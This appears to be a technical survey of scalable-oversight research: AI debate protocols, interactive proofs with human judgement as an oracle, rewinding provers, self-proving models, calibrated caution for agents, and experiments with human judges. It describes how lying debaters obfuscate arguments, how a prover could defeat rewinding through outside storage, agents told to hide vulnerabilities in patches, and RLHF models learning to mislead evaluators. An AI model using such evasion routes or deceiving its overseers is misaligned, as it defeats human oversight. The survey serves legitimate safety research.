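In one of their examples, two players debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska player objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali player replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or the weather, because each reply has to answer the last one. A short debate can therefore settle a question even when there are far too many relevant arguments and counterarguments to read.

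### A sum of 1,024 numbers

Suppose a claimant states the total of 1,024 numbers to a judge who has time to look at only one of them. The claimant splits the total into two sums, one for the first 512 numbers and one for the rest. The opponent picks the half it disputes, the claimant splits that half in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up.

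Let $S$ be the true total and $L$ and $R$ the true half-sums, and put hats on the claimant's versions. The judge checks that the claimed halves add up to the claimed total, so

$$\hat S - S = (\hat L - L) + (\hat R - R)$$

If the total is false, the left side is not zero, so at least one term on the right is not zero. For example, if the true total is 52,200 and the claimant says 52,300, the halves it states must together be 100 too high. The same equation applies to the false half in the next round, so an opponent that always picks a false half will arrive at a false number, which the judge will recognise. A claimant who states the true total can give true half-sums throughout and win whatever the opponent picks.

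The opponent has to know which half is false, which it can find out by adding up the numbers. If it picked at random and the claimant always put the whole error in one half, the opponent would have a 50% chance in each round of picking the half with no error. It would have to pick the false half ten times in a row to expose the lie, so it would fail in 1,023 games out of 1,024.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below $2^n$. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. But the number of steps in the fastest counting method they cite grows roughly as $2^{n/2}$, so the players may need enormous computing power.

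### The PSPACE theorem

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the length $n$ of the question, for example as $n^2$ and not as $2^n$. Let $H$ be an efficient judge that answers yes or no. If one player can show the judge a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an $x$ such that $H(q,x)=1$?" These questions make up the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If an opponent can reply with $y$, the first player needs an $x$ that survives every reply. With more turns, the question becomes

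$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover the whole of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues' theorem follows directly. For every problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the correct answer. The players choose the $x$'s in turn, and the judge evaluates $H$ once at the end.

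Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem. A novice cannot tell who is winning in a difficult position, but can count the score once two perfect players have finished the game.

The theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, the players must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate also requires one of the two models to argue for the truth, while other proofs do not need a truthful player.

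The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw a digit that the judge, a neural network, could not see. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. With debate, its accuracy was 88.9%, even though the experimenters counted a digit as a loss if any of the nine possible lies would have won. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could switch digits during the game, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The players chose pixels by searching through possible games, with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether models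 can learn to debate well.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent with limited computing power may be unable to find the false half. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people on physics questions in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

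Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. A liar claims that it has no such factors and splits the claim in two, saying that there is no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Both debaters know that the argument is flawed somewhere, but an opponent who could reliably pick the false part at every split could factor the number. The opponent can only say that one of the steps must be wrong, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long and correct proof. The judge can hardly tell the two cases apart, because any single step the judge checks will almost certainly be true.

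Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could argue that the proof behind the fast test is so simple that someone would have found any flaw in it. The arguments about physics were harder to dismiss, because nothing obvious distinguished them from long honest ones. The liar builds its argument by choosing a subclaim that sounds reasonable, supports its answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defending that subclaim in the same way. After ten choices, if the chances are independent, the probability that all ten subclaims are true is about 1 in 1,000. The liar therefore almost certainly has a false premise to build on, though it may not know which one.

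Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust an argument only when checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short compared with the computation available in training or robust enough that a few flaws cannot overturn it. Debate can then solve only problems in the complexity class MA, for which an efficient judge can check a complete written proof with the help of random choices.

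This excludes much of what experts know. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience, but unable to write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions are like this.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to accept the limit and reduce how much human judgement debate needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a task of $T$ steps, some of which require human judgement. One player writes out every step. The other reads them all and points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest player needs about $T \log T$ units of work, not much more than the task itself takes, and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same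 however large $T$ is. Obfuscation fails because every step is written down and the honest player has time to check them all.

Cross-examination spares the judge from reading the full text. The judge can question a fresh copy of a player that has not seen the rest of the debate, so a liar's copies may contradict each other. For players with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

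Human judgements vary, so the 2023 paper also covers judges whose answers vary randomly. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study it considers flawed. The model must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the model loses if the share who agree is too far from 75%. Whenever the procedure needs a random number, both players contribute to it so that neither can choose a convenient one. This solves a problem the 2018 paper left open, in which a liar simulating a random process could choose steps that were each plausible but led to an extremely unlikely outcome.

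The number of human judgements now depends on how sensitive the task is to small changes in human opinion. Suppose that changing the probability of every human answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. The protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to $K^2$, so it saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a task of a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with legal contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost millions of dollars. But if a contract is sound only when every clause is sound, $K$ is about as large as the number of clauses, and the theorem for variable judgements does not guarantee any saving.

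The fixed number of judgements can also be very large, so the result shows that human effort need not grow with the length of the task, but not that the effort is practical. Even with $K=1$, the protocol as written has to detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability, which takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter proof might need far fewer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the main restriction is that there must be a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. A very capable model may reach correct answers for which no such argument of manageable length exists. They also intend the debate to continue after training, without human judges, as a check on the model's answers. A user would trust the first model's answer as long as the second raised no objection.

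### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step gives up the main advantage of the sum game, which is that the players examine only one path through the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to recover this advantage without allowing obfuscation again. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

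The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward to the extent that this agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
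3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
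6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the human judge decides it. The prover wins or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

After the opening, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover has to show that a particular probability is wrong, while the estimator never has to find an error.

Suppose a lying prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which one. The estimator can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance, which agrees with the estimator's initial view. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so obfuscation gains it nothing on average.

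However, a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a correct proof with ten necessary steps. It claims that one step is false but that it doesn't know which. Its probability for the whole proof is then wrong by 1, but its probability for each step is wrong by only 0.1, so the honest prover can win back little in the next round. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes, and the increase needed depends on the argument. Let $m$ (the paper's $\rho$) be the smallest number such that, if the probability of every subclaim is wrong by at most $e$, the probability that these probabilities imply for the main claim is wrong by at most $m \cdot e$. For a proof with ten necessary steps, $m$ is 10.

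An argument is more stable when its conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most $e$, this happens with probability at most $4e$, however their errors are correlated. So $m$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

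The stakes grow by a factor of $m$ each round. To see why this works, take $m=2$ and a single split before the judge decides, with stakes of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Suppose the correct answer is yes and the prover says so. Let $e$ be how much too low the estimator's opening probability is, and $f$ its largest error on any subclaim. An honest prover says "too low", chooses the subclaim with that largest error, and earns on average at least

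$$\tfrac14(1-e) + \tfrac12(e - 2f) + f = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{e}{4}$$

The $f$ terms cancel, so the estimator gains nothing by shifting its error to the subclaims. Any opening error $e$ only increases the prover's reward. The estimator does best by being honest, which still leaves the prover with a reward of 1/4.

With $d$ splits, an honest prover earns at least $1/m^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. This holds on almost every question if the prover can answer all the subclaims and can find at least one stable way to split the question. For a prover that is right on only a fraction $p$ of questions, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

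$$\frac{p}{m^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small margin chosen in advance. If $\eta$ is small enough, being right earns more than any policy that is often wrong, which is what training-time oversight requires. The limit on a dishonest prover does not depend on stability. If the only way to argue for a true answer is unstable, the protocol may reject the answer, but it doesn't start rewarding lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, in Lean, and using debate for evidence of a fuzzier kind.

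Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The July 2026 revision defines stability by the probability of each subclaim taken separately, rather than by conditional probabilities as before.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof's upper limit on how much more is large. It includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The reward for honesty is also small. With $m=4$ and five splits, it is 1/4,096, compared with stakes of 1 in the last round. This is still better than checking at random when $m$ is much smaller than $q$, but the advantage disappears for a proof in which every step is necessary, because $m$ then equals $q$.

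### When the judge is wrong

Debate can magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge in the sum game always misreads one of the 1,024 numbers, seeing 151 where the list has 51. A liar can then claim a total that is 100 too high and put the extra 100 in whichever half contains that number. The honest opponent has to follow the false half, so it leads the judge to the misread number. The judge misreads about 0.1% of the numbers, but the liar wins every time. A dishonest opponent can use the same number to defeat an honest claimant.

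The MNIST experiment shows a milder version of this. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered. In debates, successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and players could especially easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only the bright pixels, so an honest player had no way to show that part of an 8 was missing.

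They worry that human judges will show belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to those who judge well, or training people to judge better.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) treats the human as a function $H$ that gives variable answers to questions, and the rest of the procedure as a machine $M$ that consults $H$. Debate theory then assumes the combination $M(H)$ is safe. This assumption covers both the random errors that $M$ can average out and the systematic errors that it cannot.

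Hilton and Irving look for protocols that still work when the judge is wrong on a small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones. They consider one protocol designed to tolerate such a fraction and others that resemble cross-examination. They also ask which distribution of questions the fraction should be measured over. The choice matters because the judge in the sum game is wrong about 0.1% of numbers chosen at random but 100% of those the liar leads to. Tolerating errors also requires a question whose answer doesn't depend on any single judgement. The sum doesn't meet this requirement, because changing one number changes the total.

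In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that systematic errors are likely in alignment research itself, because much of it consists of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The online version also describes a difficulty with debate, which has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a conclusion rests on the majority of nine studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times. If all nine rely on the same instrument and are wrong only when it is faulty, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A judge who sees only one study would have trouble telling these cases apart. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate allows for errors that occur together, but the players still have to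 estimate how closely the errors are linked.

### Equilibrium and training

Even with a perfect judge, training may not find the equilibrium that a theorem describes. In the sum game, an honest claimant wins whatever the opponent does, so once the claimant has learned to be honest, nothing rewards the opponent for keeping its ability to find a false half. If the opponent loses that ability and starts choosing halves at random, the players are still in equilibrium, because the claimant already wins every game and the opponent cannot change that. But a lying claimant would now win 1,023 games out of 1,024, so training gives the claimant almost no incentive to stay honest.

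Irving and colleagues foresaw this cycle, in which both players learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, so that one can start lying again and win. Training against a collection of earlier opponents prevents it only sometimes. Training can at best bring players close to an equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues had no proof that such players would be nearly honest.

Many of the theorems show that honesty is a winning strategy without showing that it is the only one. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, the proof guarantees that some honest strategy beats every opponent, but a dishonest strategy may do just as well against the opponent that training produces. A player with the right answer can also win with a false argument for it if the opponent doesn't notice. Even honest play may be harmful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that players who follow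 the rules can still disclose unwanted information in what they write.

Prover-estimator debate has a stronger theorem, which covers every approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator gives nearly its best reply, and the prover's strategy is nearly the best one given such replies. Under slightly stricter conditions than before, the prover's answers are correct on more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions. "Nearly" means within $\varepsilon/m^{d+1}$ of the best possible reward. With $m=4$, five splits ($d=5$) and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct, but only if both players are within about 0.0000024 of the best reward they could get. A training run could easily stop improving before it came that close.

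The proof also does not provide a way to train the estimator. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists by constructing one, repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in the cases that matter, so training has to find a good estimator by other means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best reply. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the protocol with small language models and report that the models did not learn the behaviour that the theory's incentives favour.

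In principle, developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, since a prover that is often wrong cannot earn as much as an honest one against a good estimator. But an estimator that was weak or avoided exploring better replies would let a lying prover earn just as much. Developers would therefore also need the safety case's exploration guarantee to interpret the reward.

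## Proofs that a weak checker can catch a false answer

The theorems about debate describe which strategies succeed when training reaches or nears an equilibrium, but a developer looking at one answer from a finished model cannot easily tell how close training came. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, offer a guarantee that does not depend on how training went.

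### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak checker (the "verifier" in computer science) questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise it has to guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

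An interactive proof has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim. Soundness means that for every false claim and every possible prover,

$$\Pr[\text{the checker accepts}] \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small number and the probability comes from the checker's own random choices. If $\delta$ is 1/3, then 26 independent repetitions reduce a liar's chance to less than one in a trillion.

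An equilibrium theorem shows that lying earns less reward than honesty when the players choose their strategies nearly as well as they can. A model that doesn't respond to the reward, or that stopped learning too early, might still lie successfully. Soundness, by contrast, covers every strategy, including those of a model that is scheming against the checker. It also covers honest mistakes, because the checker tests whether the claim is true, not whether the model is lying. But the checker also rejects a correct answer if the model cannot prove it.

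In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince an efficient checker of any true claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that the 2018 debate theorem covers. His result doesn't require a second model or a truthful player, but it does not extend to computations that involve human judgement.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Classical interactive proofs assume the checker has complete instructions for the computation. Shamir's method turns those instructions into algebra, which the checker can test at random points. Nobody can write such instructions for a lawyer's opinion of a clause, so theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a fixed function that answers each question but whose inner workings are hidden. A database or the web can also serve as an oracle. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws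 the company has broken. The rules for combining judgements about the pages could be written out, and each judgement would be a query to the oracle.

A proof system relativises if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. The debate theorem relativises, but Shamir's does not. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite the view of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

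No efficient proof system with a single prover lets a weak checker catch false answers for all computations. Suppose a computation asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a dishonest prover needs to falsify only one. A checker that looks up 1,000 of the answers has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and if the oracle's answers follow no pattern, nothing else reveals it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general version of this result in 2025. In a debate, an honest opponent could point to the false answer.

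### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The basic protocol then has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
2. The prover shows that these answers lead to the claimed output. This step does not involve the oracle, so a classical proof system can handle it.
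3. The checker picks some of the recorded answers at random, puts the same questions to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that $t$ random checks miss all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 300 checks, the chance of a miss is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, so the checker catches the lie about 95% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes about 1,375 checks. These numbers are the same whether the record contains ten thousand answers or a billion.

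When later questions depend on earlier answers, a recorded answer counts as wrong only if the oracle would have answered that particular question differently. Suppose a legal review starts by deciding which country's law applies. A false answer there changes every later question but counts as only one wrong answer, so the review is not robust.

The prover also has to commit to its record before it learns which answers the checker will look up. Otherwise it could answer those questions truthfully but use false answers in the computation. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole record. It cannot then change an answer without breaking the cryptography. Another protocol uses no cryptography, but the checker's work grows with the length of the computation.

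A third protocol works for computations that aren't robust, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $k$ agree at at most $k$ points, so comparing them at one point chosen at random from an enormous number will almost certainly reveal a difference. Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, which a standard method can turn into polynomials. The protocol would be hard to use with people because the random point usually doesn't correspond to a question a person could answer.

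Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers is unreliable. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

But asking more people about each question is not enough. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is sound only if every clause is. With one reviewer per clause, one wrong answer in 1,000 can change the verdict. With 101 reviewers per clause, 51 wrong answers about a single clause can change it, or only 0.05% of the 101,000 answers. The checker would then need about 5,900 random checks to catch a lie 95% of the time, which is more work than asking one person about every clause. The extra reviewers protect this verdict against scattered human mistakes, but not against a liar that gives all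 its false answers about one clause. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues found a way, without cryptography, to stop the prover from changing its record to suit the checker's questions. A developer who runs a model can save its state and restore it later, but cannot do this with an outside party. In their rewindable interactive proofs, the prover computes its record and keeps it. The checker then saves the prover's state, asks for one part of the record, restores the saved state and asks for another part. Restoring the state erases the earlier questions from the prover's memory, so its answers cannot depend on them and are as fixed as if it had written down the whole record beforehand.

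The prover encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so the encoded versions of any two different records differ in many places. The checker can therefore test the record by reading only a small part of the encoded version.

Their theorem covers a robust computation with $S$ steps, an input of length $n$ and an output of length $m$, and its time and query bounds omit constant and logarithmic factors. The checker processes the description of the computation once, in time proportional to $n+m+S$. It then checks each proof in time $n+m+1/\varepsilon$, using $1/\varepsilon$ oracle queries. The honest prover's time is proportional to the length of the computation. A false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the protocol makes 180 oracle queries per run, so the 26 runs needed to bring that probability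 below one in a trillion would take 4,680 queries.

The table compares this with the earlier protocols, again omitting constant and logarithmic factors. $\ell$ is the number of oracle queries in the original computation, $D$ is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and $d$ is the number of stages in which oracle queries depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Restriction | Checker's oracle queries | Checker's time | Liars it covers |
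|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, no cryptography | Robust computation | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | All |
| Chen and colleagues, hashing | Robust computation | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | Those with limited computing power |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomials | Low-degree oracle | 1 | $n$ | Those with limited computing power |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | Robust computation | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$, after preprocessing | All that the checker can rewind |

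Avoiding cryptography matters more when the prover may be superhuman. Guan and colleagues mention recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would undermine some cryptographic assumptions. Rewinding also made the prover about twice as fast when they adapted an existing cryptographic proof system to use it.

They also measured how many oracle queries the full protocol needed in an experiment based on the 2018 MNIST debates. The oracle was a classifier that predicted from six pixels whether a handwritten digit was, for example, a 5. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and returned the majority answer. The computation made between 256 and $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) queries, while the checker made about 76 at every size. Reversing the result would typically have required changing around 31% of the answers, so the checker was extremely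 unlikely to miss a lie in 76 checks.

The checker saved computing time only on large computations. With 256 queries, it took almost 7,000 times as long as running the computation directly. It became faster than the direct computation at about seven million queries, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation at the largest sizes. The classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so each query took almost no time. If each query required a person or a large model, the protocol would save time with far fewer queries.

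This task didn't really need a prover, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. A checker could estimate the majority on its own from about the same number of random queries. They also selected the 50 images partly for robustness. Their prover was an ordinary program, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model could serve as the prover.

### Conditions on the task, the people and the model

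The checker needs a description of the computation, even if it could never run all of it. People can specify a clause-by-clause review of a contract, but not the computation that produces a good research plan, and a model may reach its answer in a way that nobody can write down. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks people do not know how to do is an open problem. This is a serious gap, because scalable oversight is meant for many such tasks.

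The oracle also has to be right, because the proof shows only that the output follows from the answers people would actually give. Robustness helps, because the output is still correct if people are wrong about at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. In the sum game, a liar could lead the judge to the one number the judge misread, but here the checker chooses at random where to look. If a shared bias makes people wrong about more than that fraction, the protocol can certify a false conclusion.

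The honest prover needs the oracle's answers to run the computation, but nobody would ask people millions of questions, so a model would have to predict their answers. If it predicts 99% of them correctly, a true result has only a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. The checker could allow a few disagreements. For a computation with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an honest model would have about three wrong answers among the 300, while a false result would have more than 30 on average, so a limit of 12 would separate them well. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) also allows the prover and checker to get different results from the same input, but it concerns statistical claims about models rather than the output of a computation.

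*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the checker as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. In practice, a program would have to do the checker's arithmetic, and people would answer only the sampled questions.

Rewinding also requires the model to have no memory that survives the restoration. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use outside storage. A model that answers only from its weights and a saved conversation is easy to rewind. But an agent with internet access could save a note online about the first question and read it before answering the second.

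### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed checker. A user can infer little from average accuracy about whether a particular answer is right. A self-proving model should be able to prove most of its answers, while the checker's soundness protects the user from a false answer to any question.

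Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 252 and 198, a model could answer 18 and give the single equation $18 = 4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198$ as proof. The checker confirms that the equation is correct and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 18, so none can be larger than 18. The same reasoning applies to any pair of numbers, so a false answer always fails at least one of the two checks.

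Slides from an MIT course describe two ways to train these models. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the checker has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own proofs and is rewarded when the checker accepts one.

A sound checker passes every lie with probability at most $\delta$, including lies that training discovers. This makes it a much safer source of reward than the checker in the earlier worked example, where training found a rare lie that almost always passed.

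Such a checker is hard to find. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed checkers and proof systems. This approach suits tasks such as arithmetic, and machine-checked mathematics works similarly. A learned checker might cover more tasks, but its soundness would depend on how well it was trained.

### A statistical guarantee for agents

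An AI agent takes many actions, and often no proof can show that an action is harmless. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a weaker guarantee for such agents, which limits how often they cause harm over a long period. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score $U(a)$ for how useful it is. One of them is a safe fallback $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score the actions. The penalty for an action is its total difference from the fallback in the overseers' scores $q_i$:

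$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

The system takes the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. It then observes the loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one in the simplest case, and adjusts its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful action, so $\lambda$ stays level when one action in 20 is harmful.

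Let $\lambda_0$ be the starting value of $\lambda$ and $L_T$ the average loss over the first $T$ actions. Adding up the adjustments shows that $L_T$ exceeds $\alpha$ by $(\lambda_T-\lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. But $\lambda$ cannot keep rising. Above some level $\bar\lambda$ the agent always chooses the fallback, which causes no loss, and $\lambda$ falls again. This gives the theorem

$$L_T \le \alpha + \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}\right)$$

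The last term shrinks as the agent takes more actions. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It also holds if the overseers are poor judges, as long as they score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. Poor overseers make the agent less useful, because $\lambda$ has to rise further before it stops harmful actions.

The guarantee depends on having a safe fallback and observing the loss after each action. Overman and Bayati show that bounded delays and random errors in the observed loss weaken the guarantee only slightly. Undiscovered harm is more serious because it counts as zero loss and makes the system less cautious.

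The experimenters tested the method on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a coding benchmark. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, and half the time the experimenters told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The patch written with the least effort was the fallback. Ten reviewers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each patch and four random files from the project.

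With a target harm rate of 5%, 5.0% of the chosen patches contained a planted vulnerability, and 14.3% solved the issue. Always using the fallback solved 12.0%, while always using the most thorough patch solved 29.0% but let through a vulnerability 55.0% of the time. The harm rate stayed fairly close to the target at other settings, with the largest deviation being four percentage points at a target of 25%.

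The reviewers seem to have contributed little to this result. A developer could get the same 5% harm rate by using the thorough patch on a random 9% of issues and the fallback on the rest, which would solve about 13.5% of all issues. At the other targets, the reviewers beat this random method by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, or one to four issues out of 300. The random method would require knowing the harm rate in advance, whereas Overman and Bayati's system learns how cautious to be. But it learned from losses that the experimenters could observe perfectly, because they knew where they had asked for vulnerabilities.

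In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations. In one game, a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2%, probably because 100 steps were too few for the last term of the bound to become negligible. The games had no "do nothing" option, so the fallback was the action with the fewest violations, as judged by separate calls to Sonnet 4.5. The system therefore needed a judgement of each action's harm before choosing one.

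Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after it has observed harm, and a 5% target allows one harmful action in 20 indefinitely.

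## Experiments with human judges

The proofs assume that people judge most questions correctly, or at least the ones the checker asks them. Experiments can measure how often people judge correctly, with and without a protocol to help them.

### Judging without help

RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For 250 questions per task, people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to choose between two answers. In the programming task, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether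 a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

The rewards approximated human judgement. One reading model learned from a reward model based on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and another learned from a reward model based on users' preferences between chatbots. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests.

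| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

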